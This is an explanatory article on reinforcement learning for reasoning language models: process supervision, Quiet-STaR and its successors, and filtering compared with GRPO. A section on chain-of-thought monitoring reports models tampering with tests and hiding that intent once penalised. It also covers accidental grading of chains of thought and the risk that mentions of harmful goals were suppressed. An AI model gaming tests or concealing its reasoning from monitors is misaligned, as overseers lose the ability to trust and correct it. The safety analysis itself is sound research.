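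Trained judges have been more useful where no answer key exists. In *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025), DeepSeek trained a language model to grade complete proofs written in ordinary language, and used its grades as a reward for a model that writes proofs. This comes close to a new source of reward, since it measures the quality of an argument without a known answer or a formal checker. But it appeared 14 months after o1, so it isn't evidence that o1 had anything similar. The reward behind R1's reasoning was simpler than the verifiers that Uesato and colleagues had trained in 2022.

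### Whether to reward the chain of thought

Lightman and colleagues also argued that process supervision is safer because it directly rewards reasoning that people endorse, while outcome supervision rewards whatever produces a good result. They found no conflict between safety and performance, since process supervision also gave the better verifier.

Uesato and colleagues make a related argument about tampering, where a system influences the feedback it receives. An assistant trained to maximise users' overall satisfaction might learn to steer them towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. If people instead evaluate each action on its own merits, an action earns no extra reward for a change it later causes in the user's preferences.

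The opposite worry is that rewarding good-looking reasoning teaches a model to hide bad reasoning. Suppose a coding model earns 1 point when its program passes the tests. Honest attempts pass 30% of the time, and tampering with the tests always works. A monitor then deducts 1 point whenever the chain of thought mentions tampering:

| Behaviour | Average reward before the penalty | Average reward after the penalty |
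|---|---|---|
| Honest attempt | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Tampering, with the plan written out | 1 | 0 |
| Tampering, with no mention of it | 1 | 1 |

The penalty removes the reward for openly planned tampering, but silent tampering still gets more reward than honest work. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) reports this kind of effect. OpenAI's reasoning models often stated their intentions plainly, with phrases such as "Let's hack", and a second language model could detect these thoughts. Penalising them did not stop most of the misbehaviour and made models hide their intent. OpenAI therefore recommended against applying strong optimisation pressure to the chain of thought.

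The disagreement is partly about different kinds of text. Lightman and colleagues' labellers judged short solutions to problems whose steps they could check. A frontier model's private reasoning may run to thousands of words, and its monitor may have much less knowledge of the task than the model. Process supervision is safest when the judge can recognise bad reasoning however the model words it, because training against a judge that recognises only open admissions mostly removes the admissions rather than the bad reasoning.

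OpenAI has since had a policy against grading chains of thought when training reasoning models. Under this policy, the reward depends on what the model produces or does, which makes the training much closer to outcome supervision. The policy is only indirect evidence about o1, which OpenAI trained before publishing the 2025 results.

The policy has proved hard to follow. OpenAI's *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* disclosed in 2026 that some training runs for released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking, had exposed chains of thought to automated graders. The company found no clear loss of monitorability, which is how reliably a monitor can detect bad behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. Anthropic had made a similar mistake that exposed chains of thought in 8% of reinforcement-learning episodes for three of its models.

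The safety organisation Redwood Research examined OpenAI's evidence in *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* and mostly agreed with OpenAI's conclusions. The affected grader had scored 1.5% of the samples for GPT-5.4 Thinking. But Redwood noted that if the model had mentioned a harmful goal in one in a thousand of those samples and received a lower reward each time, it could have learned to leave such goals out while its overall monitorability score stayed the same. Redwood estimated a roughly 3% chance that training had suppressed such mentions.

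Hiding the chain of thought from graders may not be enough to keep it informative. Redwood Research notes that rewarding only a model's outputs can also change its reasoning, and that a model fine-tuned on an earlier model's outputs may inherit its habits. It considers both effects plausibly more important than the small amount of accidental grading of the chain of thought.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards also seems to make it harder for models to disguise their reasoning on request. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* describes a 2026 study that gave models instructions about their chains of thought, such as answering a genetics question without using the word "chromosome". Training with verifiable rewards reduced their success rate by more than a factor of ten. GPT-5.4 Thinking succeeded only 0.3% of the time with chains of 10,000 characters.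 But the study tested whether models can hide their reasoning when told to, and a reward could still teach a model to omit something without being told to.

Monitoring also depends on the model reasoning in text. According to The Next Web's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026), safety researchers believe that GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model from September 2026, does less of its reasoning in visible text. If they are right, step-by-step feedback on its chain of thought would miss some steps.

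## Quiet-STaR: learning to think on ordinary text

All the methods so far need problems whose solutions can be checked. That limits what a model can practise on, because good question sets take work to build and cover only some kinds of reasoning. But reading almost any text involves reasoning, because readers have to fill in what the writer left unsaid, such as the missing steps in a proof. In *Quiet-STaR*, Zelikman, Harik and colleagues (2024) therefore tried to teach a model to reason by training it on ordinary web pages. The model writes a short hidden thought after every token, and training reinforces the thoughts that help it predict the words that follow.

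The text serves as the answer key, so nobody has to write questions. Zelikman and colleagues present this as a generalisation of STaR, which trains on rationales that reach a known answer. Real models are far from perfect at predicting text, and a thought lets them break a hard prediction into smaller steps. The paper points out that thoughts would not help a model that already predicted text perfectly.

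### Think, talk, learn

Quiet-STaR has three steps.

In the *think* step, the model writes a thought after every token in a passage. Writing them one at a time would be very slow, so Quiet-STaR generates them in parallel. A language model already predicts the next token at every position each time it processes a text, and the program samples one token from each prediction to start every thought. It then repeats the process, with a mask that lets each thought see only the text before it and its own earlier tokens. For a passage of 256 tokens and thoughts of 12 tokens, this takes about 12 passes through the model instead of 3,072.

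Two new tokens mark where a thought starts and ends. Zelikman and colleagues initially gave both tokens the internal representation of a dash, since writers often use dashes for a pause. Training then adjusted both representations.

*Talk.* A pre-trained model has never seen thoughts in the middle of its text, so at first they make its predictions worse. A small extra network, the mixing head, therefore decides how much each thought should count. If it gives the thought a weight of w, the combined prediction is

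log p = w · log p(with the thought) + (1 − w) · log p(without it),

followed by rescaling so that the probabilities sum to 1. Suppose the next word has a probability of 10% without the thought and 40% with it. At w = 0.5, the combined value before rescaling is 20%. A weight near 0 leaves the original prediction almost unchanged, so a bad thought does little harm.

*Learn.* The program samples several thoughts at each position and scores them on the real continuation. The reward for a thought T is

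r(T) = log p(X | T) − the average of log p(X | T′) over all the thoughts T′ sampled there,

where X is the next few tokens of the text and p is the combined prediction. REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient method that Anthony and colleagues had compared with expert iteration, then makes thoughts with a high reward more probable. A separate next-token loss trains the mixing head and keeps the model good at ordinary prediction.

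One of the training texts explains that magnesium nitride can be "formed by heating the metal". Suppose the model samples two thoughts after "can be". After the first thought, which states the equation for the reaction, the model assigns the real continuation a probability of 8%. After the second, which is about the colour of magnesium, it assigns 2%. The logarithms are −2.53 and −3.91, and their average is −3.22, so the first thought gets a reward of +0.69 and the second −0.69.

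Zelikman and colleagues dropped the negative rewards because training was more stable without them, though they note this may introduce some bias. The model therefore learns only from the first thought. This is close to filtered fine-tuning, except that the filter keeps thoughts that beat the average and weights them by how much they beat it.

The reward compares thoughts only with each other. If the model would have given the continuation a 20% probability without a thought, both thoughts made the prediction worse, but the first would still get a positive reward. Zelikman and colleagues also tried rewarding a thought for its improvement over no thought. This worked fairly well, but comparing several thoughts did better by about 0.5 points on GSM8K and 3 on CommonsenseQA. Scoring more than one future token added another 0.3 and 3.1 points, respectively.

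### Results on Mistral 7B

Zelikman and colleagues trained the base version of Mistral 7B on OpenWebMath, a collection of technical web pages, and on C4, a more general collection. They then tested it on questions it had not trained on, without showing it worked examples or having it write out its working before answering.

| Training | GSM8K | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 5.9% | 36.3% |
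| Quiet-STaR on C4 | 8.1% | 42.6% |
| Quiet-STaR on OpenWebMath | 10.9% | 47.2% |

Longer thoughts gave larger gains. Accuracy eventually fell in several runs, which the researchers attributed to the lack of training on the test tasks. Huang, Xiong and colleagues (2025) later repeated the experiment in *Fast Quiet-STaR* and got similar gains, from 4.9% to 9.8% on GSM8K and from 35.4% to 45.3% on CommonsenseQA. They trained for only 100 steps, or about 200,000 tokens of text.

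The thoughts also helped when the model wrote an ordinary chain of thought. With a majority vote over eight solutions, accuracy on GSM8K rose from 40.6% to 47.7%, a difference of nine problems on a test of only 128. The base model's 40.6% is far above the 10.9% that Quiet-STaR reached without writing out its steps. Voting accounts for some of that gap, but writing out the steps seems to have helped this model much more than the hidden thoughts did.

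The thoughts made little difference on the average token. Most tokens are easy to predict, as when "ing" follows "run-", so thinking can't add much. The gains were concentrated on hard tokens, such as the name of a theorem or the start of the next step in a proof. Some useful thoughts were close to guesses at the next words. For example, one thought contained "the more difficult" before the text continued with "trickiest for students".

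### The cost of thinking at every token

Quiet-STaR produces a whole thought for each token of output. Huang and colleagues found that with 16 thought tokens, the first output token took 0.738 seconds to appear, compared with 0.028 seconds for the original Mistral. Writing 128 tokens after a 256-token prompt took 52.7 seconds instead of 3.2.

Most of this effort goes to tokens that don't need it. Quiet-STaR has no way to choose when to start or end a thought, because the mixing head weights a thought only after the model has written it. Zelikman and colleagues suggest moving the mixing head before the thought, so the model could skip thoughts that would get a low weight. They expect this to be harder, because the head would have to predict a thought's usefulness without seeing it.

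### Successors in 2025

Three later methods kept the idea of learning to think from text but changed the reward: Fast Quiet-STaR, Reinforcement Pre-Training (RPT; Dong, Dong et al., 2025), and Reinforcement Learning Pre-training (*RLP*; Hatamizadeh, Akter et al., 2025).

| Method | Reward | Baseline | Result at matched compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast Quiet-STaR, final version | How much better it predicts a token than the thinking model does | The thinking model | Same response time: 41.0% on four benchmarks, against 32.0% for the original Mistral |
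| RPT | 1 if the predicted text matches the real text, otherwise 0 | Other samples at the same position | Same training compute: 36.7% on mathematics, against 46.0% for RLP |
| RLP | Gain in the log-probability of the next token | A copy of the model that doesn't think, then other samples | Same training compute: 43.4% on mathematics and science, against 38.0% for ordinary training |

Fast Quiet-STaR shortens the thoughts in stages, from 16 tokens to 12 and then 8. With 8 thought tokens, it averaged 41.7% on the four benchmarks, compared with 34.5% for Quiet-STaR trained directly at that length. Fast Quiet-STaR also had about twice as many training steps, which may explain part of the difference. A final stage of reinforcement learning produces a model that writes no thoughts and still scored 41.0%.

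Most of the benefit survived without any thoughts at test time. Training may have taught the model to do the same work internally, as Huang and colleagues believe. But the 32.0% baseline had no further training on mathematical text, which could account for some of the nine-point gain. The result was less favourable on a second model, Qwen2.5-7B, where the version without thoughts rose from 48.7% to 54.4%, but Quiet-STaR with 16 thought tokens reached 57.5%.

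RPT treats each token as a question with a known answer. The model writes a long chain of thought, predicts the token, and gets a reward of 1 if the prediction matches. For example, given "Electric force grows with charge", it has to predict "size". Dong and colleagues sampled eight attempts per position and trained with GRPO. They used a small model to find tokens that are hard to predict and skipped the rest, which is one way to reduce Quiet-STaR's wasted computation.

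RPT chose its reward because it considered Quiet-STaR's easy to exploit, since a thought can score well just by repeating the target word. But the model can't see the target when it writes the thought, so it still has to guess the word correctly. The weakness of both rewards is that a lucky guess earns as much as a well-reasoned one.

RPT started from a 14-billion-parameter model that had learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's outputs. Dong and colleagues sorted their test tokens into three levels of difficulty. Before RPT, the model correctly predicted 41.6% of tokens at the easiest level when it predicted directly, but only 3.3% when it reasoned first. RPT raised the accuracy with reasoning to 45.1%. It also raised accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, from 68.9% to 71.1%.

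Dong and colleagues then briefly trained each model with reinforcement learning on questions with verifiable answers. The RPT model reached 58.3% and the original model 52.7%. A model that had instead continued ordinary next-token training on the same text reached 13.0%. That training had badly damaged its reasoning, so the original model is the fairer comparison for RPT.

**RLP** goes back to rewarding an increase in the probability of the next token. It measures the increase against a copy of the model that predicts the token without a thought. The copy's parameters are a slowly updated average of the model's own. If a thought raises the probability from 20% to 40%, the reward is log 2, or about 0.69.

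RLP can still reward thoughts that do harm, because its update formula removes most of the difference from Quiet-STaR. RLP samples several thoughts per position and subtracts their average reward from each reward. In the magnesium example, if the prediction without a thought is 20%, the two rewards are −0.92 and −2.30. Subtracting their average of −1.61 leaves +0.69 and −0.69, exactly as in Quiet-STaR. The no-thought prediction always cancels out because it is the same for every thought at a position.

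Hatamizadeh and colleagues argue that reinforcing the least harmful thought is correct, because it takes probability away from worse thoughts and raises the expected reward. Their proof depends on the negative rewards that Quiet-STaR dropped. RLP also has no mixing head or separate next-token loss, and its thoughts are much longer. Its better results probably come more from these changes than from the new baseline.

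Accuracy depended heavily on how long the thoughts could be. With a limit of 64 tokens, average accuracy was 11.5%, far below the untrained base model's 34.2%. With a limit of 2,048 tokens it was 42.2%, and doubling the limit again added almost nothing. Quiet-STaR had improved Mistral with thoughts of 16 tokens or fewer, perhaps because its mixing head could give bad thoughts little weight.

The comparison with ordinary training is the best evidence that models learn something extra from these rewards. With the same amount of computation, RLP scored 5.3 points higher than ordinary training, even though it used 170 million tokens of text and ordinary training used 6 billion. The comparison with RPT is less conclusive because Hatamizadeh and colleagues ran both methods on a 1.7-billion-parameter base model, whereas RPT was designed around a model that could already reason.

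Hatamizadeh and colleagues report figures in which RLP's lead shrinks with later training, although they say its gains compound. They applied RLP to an unfinished version of a 12-billion-parameter model and compared it with a version given additional ordinary pre-training. The RLP model led by 18.5 points at first, and by 2.8 points after both models went through the same fine-tuning and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Ordinary reasoning training apparently teaches much of what RLP taught.

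### Other rewards from text, and an objection

Some work has changed the unit of prediction or the form of the thought. *Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data* (2025) has the model predict the next sentence, after some instruction fine-tuning so that it can follow the task. *LoopRPT* (2026) applies RPT to models that repeatedly refine an internal state before each prediction, without writing intermediate tokens.

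*Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (2026) addresses when to think. A teacher model inserts thoughts into ordinary text where they seem useful, and a student model learns from these examples where to think and what to write. Reinforcement learning then improves the student's thoughts, using a reward from a language model judge rather than from the text itself, as in Quiet-STaR.

Other researchers have used text-prediction rewards on question sets. In VeriFree, the reward is the probability that the model gives the reference answer after its chain of thought. *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (2026) compares this with rewarding the logarithm of that probability. If a better chain of thought raises the probability of a long reference answer from 0.01% to 0.1%, the first reward rises by only 0.0009, while the second rises by 2.3. With the logarithm, a model can therefore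 learn from questions it almost never answers correctly. Both rewards work without a verifier but still require reference answers.

The main objection to learning from ordinary text is that a passage can continue in many reasonable ways. *From $P(y|x)$ to $P(y)$* (2026) argues that predicting the next token is only a proxy for reasoning, since most sentences don't have a definite answer the way a mathematics problem does. For example, "and" could reasonably follow "Electric force grows with charge", but RPT would give that prediction a reward of 0 if the text continued with a different word. Rewards based on probability handle this better, because a thought can make the real continuation more likely without ruling out the others. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes a similar method for fiction, which rewards a plan if it makes the actual next part of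 the story more predictable.

### An ancestor of o1 or a separate branch?

Quiet-STaR appeared six months before o1, and press reports linked OpenAI's project to STaR. Quiet-STaR and o1-style training both reinforce a model's own reasoning according to its results, but they differ in three important ways.

Judging by DeepSeek-R1, the reward in o1-style training comes mainly from answer keys and automatic tests. STaR's reward comes from the same source, and Quiet-STaR was an attempt to train reasoning without answer keys or tests.

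Quiet-STaR's thoughts are also only a few words long. A model can recall a formula in 16 tokens, but it can hardly try an approach, find a mistake and start again. An o1-style model writes one long chain of thought for the whole question, often thousands of tokens, before answering.

Quiet-STaR continues pre-training on general text and changes how the model predicts every token, whether or not there is a problem to solve. o1-style training instead comes after pre-training and uses tasks that the model can pass or fail.

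Quiet-STaR is therefore better described as a separate offshoot of STaR than as an ancestor of o1. Similarly, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists chain-of-thought prompting, majority voting, STaR and trained verifiers among the work that led to reasoning models, but not Quiet-STaR. OpenAI could have used a text-prediction reward somewhere in o1's training without disclosing it, but nothing it has published suggests that it did.

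The clearest influence is in the other direction, since by 2025 researchers were using the methods of o1-style training to pursue Quiet-STaR's original aim. RPT began with a model trained on R1's outputs, and both RPT and RLP use long chains of thought and GRPO-style updates.

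## From keeping correct samples to policy gradients

STaR, RFT and ReST-EM train on correct samples and discard the rest. DeepSeek trained R1 with GRPO, a policy-gradient method that also uses the incorrect ones. Whether o1-style training introduced a new learning rule depends on how much the two approaches differ. The two are closely related in theory. In experiments, GRPO's lead over filtering has ranged from almost nothing to 11 percentage points.

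### One formula with different weights

Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, introduced GRPO seven months before OpenAI released o1. They also showed that filtered fine-tuning and policy gradients are versions of one update. For a question q and a solution o made up of |o| tokens, every method moves the model's parameters in the direction

w · (1/|o|) · Σ ∇log p(next token | q, earlier tokens), summed over the tokens of o,

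averaged over many questions and solutions. The sum is the same as in ordinary fine-tuning. A positive weight w makes the solution more probable, a negative weight makes it less probable, and a weight of 0 leaves it out.

Training methods then differ in where the solutions come from, what scores them, and how the score becomes a weight. Fine-tuning on human solutions gives each one a weight of 1. RFT samples solutions from a fixed starting model and gives correct ones a weight of 1 and wrong ones a weight of 0. Shao and colleagues also define an online version of RFT, which uses the same weights but samples from the current model throughout training.

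REINFORCE (1992) samples from the current model and uses the reward as the weight. If the reward is 1 or 0, this is the same as online RFT, except for the division by length. Most versions subtract a baseline, such as the average reward, so that worse-than-average samples get a negative weight.

PPO (proximal policy optimization, 2017) was the usual method for training chat models on human preferences. It adds a second network, about as large as the model itself, that predicts the expected reward from each point in a solution. The weight A, known as the advantage, measures how much better things turned out than this network predicted. PPO also lets a program make several updates on one batch of samples. Let s be a token's probability under the current model divided by its probability when the program sampled it. For each token, PPO maximises

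min(s · A, clip(s, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A),

where "clip" holds s between the two limits. Suppose ε is 0.2 and a token had a probability of 10% when sampled. If A is positive, the token stops contributing to the update once its probability passes 12%. If A is negative, it stops once the probability drops below 8%. This keeps the model from moving too far on the evidence of old samples.

GRPO keeps the clipping but drops the second network. It samples a group of solutions to the same question and compares their rewards:

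A = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards.

When the reward depends only on the final answer, every token in a solution gets the same advantage A. GRPO adds a penalty for drifting from a reference model. Shao and colleagues sampled 64 solutions per question and made one update on each batch. The ratio s is still 1 for every token when that update is computed, so clipping has no effect and GRPO reduces to REINFORCE with rescaled weights and a drift penalty.

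### Two correct samples out of eight

Suppose a model writes eight solutions to a problem and two are correct. With rewards of 1 and 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.433. GRPO gives each correct solution a weight of (1 − 0.25)/0.433 = 1.73 and each wrong one (0 − 0.25)/0.433 = −0.58.

| Rule | 2 of 8 correct: weight if right, if wrong | 8 of 8 correct | 0 of 8 correct |
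|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering, or REINFORCE with rewards of 1 and 0 | 1, 0 | 1 | 0 |
| REINFORCE with rewards of 1 and −1 | 1, −1 | 1 | −1 |
| REINFORCE minus the group's mean reward | 0.75, −0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| GRPO | 1.73, −0.58 | 0 | 0 |

When all eight solutions are correct, GRPO learns nothing from the problem, but filtering still trains on all eight.

The negative weights matter less than they seem to, because adding the same amount to every sample's weight doesn't change the average update. The added term is proportional to Σ p · ∇log p = Σ ∇p, which is 0 because the probabilities always sum to 1. With fresh samples and small steps, filtering and REINFORCE with a baseline therefore push the model in the same average direction on any one problem. The baseline mainly makes each update less noisy. Given eight correct solutions, filtering makes those eight more probable at the expense of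 everything else, including correct solutions it didn't sample. These effects largely cancel out over many fresh batches, but not when a program trains repeatedly on the same batch, in which case the model may settle on a few solutions.

GRPO also concentrates on problems of medium difficulty, without anyone having to select them, while filtering favours the easiest ones. With eight solutions per problem, GRPO puts a total weight of 2.6 on the correct solutions if one is correct, 4 if four are, 2.6 if seven are, and 0 if all eight are. With filtering, the totals are 1, 4, 7 and 8. ReST-EM's cap of ten solutions per problem partly corrected for this bias towards easy problems.

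A third difference is how often each method draws new samples. RFT draws them once and ReST-EM once per round, whereas GRPO usually draws them every update or every few updates. This choice is separate from how the samples are weighted, so filtering can use fresh samples too.

### Close results with repeated sampling

Havrilla, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Teaching Large Language Models to Reason with Reinforcement Learning*, compared PPO with what they call expert iteration, though their version has no tree search. It samples 96 solutions per question, removes wrong and duplicate ones, fine-tunes the pre-trained model on the rest, and repeats until accuracy levels off. They used Llama 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters and tested them on GSM8K and SVAMP, another set of school word problems. On GSM8K, they compared the methods both with and without first training the models on human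 solutions.

| Accuracy with one greedy answer (7B, 13B) | GSM8K, after human solutions | GSM8K, no human solutions | SVAMP, no human solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before either method | 41%, 48% | 5%, 3% | 6%, 5% |
| Repeated filtering | 48%, 53% | 31%, 40% | 58%, 69% |
| PPO | 44%, 51% | 32%, 41% | 44%, 51% |

Filtering scored clearly higher than PPO on SVAMP, and slightly higher on GSM8K when the model had first been trained on human solutions. PPO was one point ahead in the remaining test. Adding a trained verifier to the reward raised the smaller model's PPO score on GSM8K to 46%, still below filtering.

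After training on human solutions, PPO reached its best accuracy with about 60,000 samples, while filtering used roughly ten times as many. Both still took about a day, because PPO needs more memory and generates samples more slowly. In the runs without human solutions, cutting filtering from 96 samples per question to 4 reduced its total number of samples on GSM8K to PPO's level and lowered accuracy by only a few points.

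Havrilla and colleagues offer two reasons for the close results. PPO's advantage is greatest in highly random environments, but when a model writes text, adding a given token always changes the text in the same way. They also found little sign that the models explored beyond solutions they could already write. If so, the models had little new material to learn from, even with a more sophisticated learning rule.

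A year later, Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, repeated the comparison with newer models and GRPO. In each iteration, they took 1,024 problems from a collection of about 860,000 and generated four new solutions to each. Their filtering method was RAFT, which here keeps the correct solutions and continues training the current model on them. They also built RAFT++, which adds PPO's probability ratio and clipping but still trains only on correct solutions. They tuned each method separately and averaged accuracy over three mathematics benchmarks.

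| Method | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 23.6% | 13.1% |
| RAFT | 52.3% | 25.9% |
| RAFT++ | 56.1% | 27.6% |
| REINFORCE with rewards of 1 and −1 | 53.9% | 24.2% |
| PPO | 52.5% | 26.9% |
| GRPO | 56.3% | 28.4% |

GRPO beat plain RAFT by four points on the Qwen model, but RAFT++ closed nearly all of that gap without using any wrong solutions. Most of GRPO's advantage on this model therefore seems to come from handling reused samples carefully. Clipping was essential, because using the ratio without it did worse than plain RAFT. Xiong and colleagues suspect that clipping is rare but stops tokens whose probability has changed a lot from destabilising training.

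### A wider gap when filtering samples once

Chaudhry (2026), in *Is It RL or Data?*, found a much larger difference. The task consists of generated arithmetic puzzles with a single integer as the answer. One puzzle takes the integers from 3 to 51, keeps the multiples of 8, squares them, reverses their digits and asks for the median. Chaudhry trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a 4-billion-parameter model, with both methods on three small sets of puzzles:

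- an easy set of 100, which the starting model solved in at least six of eight attempts;
- a mixed set of 100, split about evenly between easy, medium and hard;
- a curated set of 73, made up of the mixed puzzles that the model solved at least once but not every time in eight attempts.

For RFT, Chaudhry sampled 192 solutions per puzzle from the starting model in a single round and fine-tuned on the correct ones. GRPO ran for 300 updates, each using eight newly sampled solutions to each of eight puzzles. Both methods therefore used 19,200 samples on the easy and mixed sets. To avoid comparing GRPO with a badly tuned version of RFT, Chaudhry tried nine RFT settings on each set, but used a single published recipe for GRPO.

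| Training set | RFT | GRPO | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 65.9% | 74.3% | 8.4 points |
| Mixed | 69.6% | 78.8% | 9.2 points |
| Curated | 66.9% | 77.8% | 10.9 points |

The scores are averages over three training runs on 300 new puzzles. GRPO's solutions were longer and more often hit the length limit, which counted as a failure, so its scores may be slightly too low. GRPO still led when Chaudhry counted every truncated RFT solution as correct. On a separate set of harder puzzles, the limit cut off 20% to 55% of GRPO's solutions in each run, too many for a firm conclusion.

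The starting model scored 67.3%, so RFT barely improved on it in one case and did worse in the other two. GRPO's lead over RFT is therefore about as large as its lead over the starting model. Filtered fine-tuning had helped in most earlier experiments, which suggests this setting was unusually difficult for it. Chaudhry kept every correct solution to each puzzle, so only 595 of the 7,961 solutions from the mixed set came from hard puzzles. Most of GRPO's improvement from the mixed and curated sets was on hard test puzzles. The starting model solved 29% of these, the RFT models 23% to 30%, and the GRPO models 41% to 58%.

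GRPO made the model more reliable but did not widen the range of puzzles it could solve. With one randomly sampled attempt per puzzle on the full test set, accuracy rose from 42.5% to between 70% and 77%. With 64 attempts at each of 100 test puzzles, the starting model solved 98.0% at least once, and the GRPO models solved 95.7% to 96.7%.

These results come from one synthetic task, one 4-billion-parameter model and one author, with three runs per method. Training used LoRA, which changes only a small set of added parameters. Running the same trained model on a different machine could change its test score by up to 2.3 points, which is small compared with GRPO's lead but not with some of the other effects in the study.

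### Failures, difficulty and fresh samples

To find out what wrong solutions contribute, Xiong and colleagues tracked the policy's entropy, a measure of how widely it spreads its probability over different outputs. RAFT++ improved faster than GRPO at first, but slowed after about 100 iterations, and GRPO overtook it. Entropy had fallen much faster with RAFT++, so it had less variety to learn from. Raising its upper clipping limit from 1.2 to 1.28 kept entropy higher and improved the later results, still using only correct solutions. Penalising failures may therefore help mainly by preserving variety, which other methods, such as a higher clipping limit, can also do.

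Giving every failure a weight of −1 can hurt performance. On the Llama model, REINFORCE with these weights scored 3.4 points below RAFT++. When all four solutions to a problem were wrong, it lowered the probability of all four and gave the model no correct solution to learn from. Removing such problems from each batch improved performance more than any other change Xiong and colleagues tested. Removing problems with four correct solutions did little by itself, and dividing by the standard deviation added almost nothing.

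They concluded that GRPO outperforms plain REINFORCE mostly because it ignores problems on which every solution fails. This can't be the whole explanation, because subtracting the group's mean reward also gives those failed solutions a weight of 0, as in the table for eight samples. Yet when they changed REINFORCE only by subtracting the mean, it did not improve on the plain version.

Chaudhry's curated set tests whether GRPO's benefit comes from concentrating on puzzles of medium difficulty. Before training, Chaudhry predicted that giving RFT only those puzzles would recover most of the benefit. Instead, RFT scored 2.7 points lower when trained on the curated set than on the mixed one, a difference small enough to be noise. Curation also made no detectable difference to GRPO, which already filters out uninformative puzzles. By the end of training on the mixed set, 61% to 70% of its groups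 had eight identical rewards and so contributed nothing.

The experiment did not fully reproduce GRPO's selection, though. Within the curated set, a puzzle solved in seven of eight attempts still had about seven times the influence of a puzzle solved in one. An experiment that limited the number of solutions per puzzle, as ReST-EM does, would be a better test.

In *RL in Name Only?*, Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025) argue on theoretical grounds that GRPO is close to filtering. They assume, as researchers usually do, that the model's situation at each point is just the text so far and that every token gets an equal share of the final reward. A whole solution then works like a single choice with a single score, unlike a game in which each move changes what the opponent does. GRPO, they argue, therefore reduces to repeated filtered fine-tuning on the model's current samples. However, according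 to Chaudhry, the version of filtered fine-tuning they tested against GRPO used wrong solutions as well as right ones. Its similar performance therefore doesn't show that a method can discard wrong solutions without performing worse.

Chaudhry also cites Zhu and colleagues (2025), who trained on correct and incorrect samples separately. Reinforcing only correct solutions raised pass@1 but lowered pass@k for larger k. Penalising only wrong solutions often matched GRPO. This supports the view that training on failures preserves variety, and suggests that it can be useful on its own if the model is already fairly good.

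The clearest evidence about fresh samples comes from Shao and colleagues, who trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model with RFT and with online RFT. The two methods use the same rewards and weights, but online RFT samples from the current model instead of the starting one. They did about equally well early in training, when the current model still resembled the starting one, but online RFT was far ahead later.

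GRPO did better still in the same experiment. Shao and colleagues credit its varying weights, but they had also changed the reward. Online RFT used the answer key directly, while GRPO used a reward model trained on labels from the answer key. The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of the weights from that of the reward.

Chaudhry tested the effect of fresher samples by running three rounds of RFT on the curated set, each with new solutions from the latest model. This scored 3.2 points higher than a single round, or about 30% of GRPO's 10.9-point lead. The other 7.7 points can't all be attributed to learning from failures, because GRPO also refreshed its samples 300 times instead of three, used a higher learning rate and drew 19,200 samples instead of 14,016. The 3.2-point gain is also uncertain, since it is not much larger than the variation between machines and the three-round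 version trained for more steps.

### Longer reasoning without a policy gradient

*How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues, 2025) shows that filtering can lead models to write longer solutions, as training with policy gradients often does. Longer solutions are therefore weaker evidence that policy gradients changed something important.

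The main task is to multiply a long list of numbers, each either 1 or −1. A small share of the training examples list every intermediate product, while the rest give only the answer. A model easily learns to write out the intermediate products but can hardly learn to give the answer directly, so its direct answers are guesses.

Suppose 25% of the training examples are long. After ordinary next-token training, the model writes long solutions 25% of the time and short ones 75% of the time. Suppose the long solutions are always correct and the short ones are correct half the time. Out of 100 attempts, the filter keeps 25 long solutions and about 37 or 38 short ones, so 40% of the solutions in the next model's training set are long. After further rounds the share rises to 57% and then 73%, because the odds of a long solution double each time. Long solutions become more common because they are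 more often correct, even though nothing rewards length directly.

With greedy decoding, accuracy jumps from 50% to 100% when the share passes one third, because the model's most probable output changes from a short guess to a long solution. Tsilivis and colleagues prove this for STaR with a simplified linear model and a reward that checks the whole solution. Their version of STaR samples outputs at random, continues training from the latest model and uses no hints.

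They then trained small transformers with STaR, REINFORCE and GRPO. All three usually raised greedy accuracy from chance to 100% within a few updates, and solutions grew longer. STaR needed much larger batches, 3,200 samples per round versus 64 per update for the other two. It was also unstable at high temperatures when the reward depended only on the final answer. The researchers attribute this to its lack of negative rewards and to how rarely samples earned a reward.

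The starting model mattered more than the choice of method. When only 5% of the examples were long, none of the three methods worked reliably after 20,000 steps of next-token training. After 50,000 steps, all three succeeded more often.

GRPO may also tend to make solutions longer. Its formula divides by the number of tokens in a solution, so each token in a wrong solution of 1,000 tokens gets a tenth of the penalty of one in a wrong solution of 100. The model can therefore reduce the penalty per token by making its wrong solutions longer. When Chaudhry removed this division, GRPO's solutions still grew longer than the starting model's, so the division can't be the only cause.

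### Why the studies disagree

The experiments differ in more than the learning rule.

| Comparison | Training problems | How often filtering drew new samples | Lead of the policy gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Havrilla and colleagues, GSM8K | About 7,500 | 2 to 5 rounds | −4 to +1 points (PPO) |
| Xiong and colleagues, RAFT | About 860,000 | Every iteration | 2.5 to 4.0 points (GRPO) |
| Xiong and colleagues, RAFT++ | About 860,000 | Every iteration | 0.2 to 0.8 points (GRPO) |
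| Chaudhry, one round | 73 to 100 | Once | 8.4 to 10.9 points (GRPO) |
| Chaudhry, three rounds | 73 | 3 rounds | 7.7 points (GRPO) |

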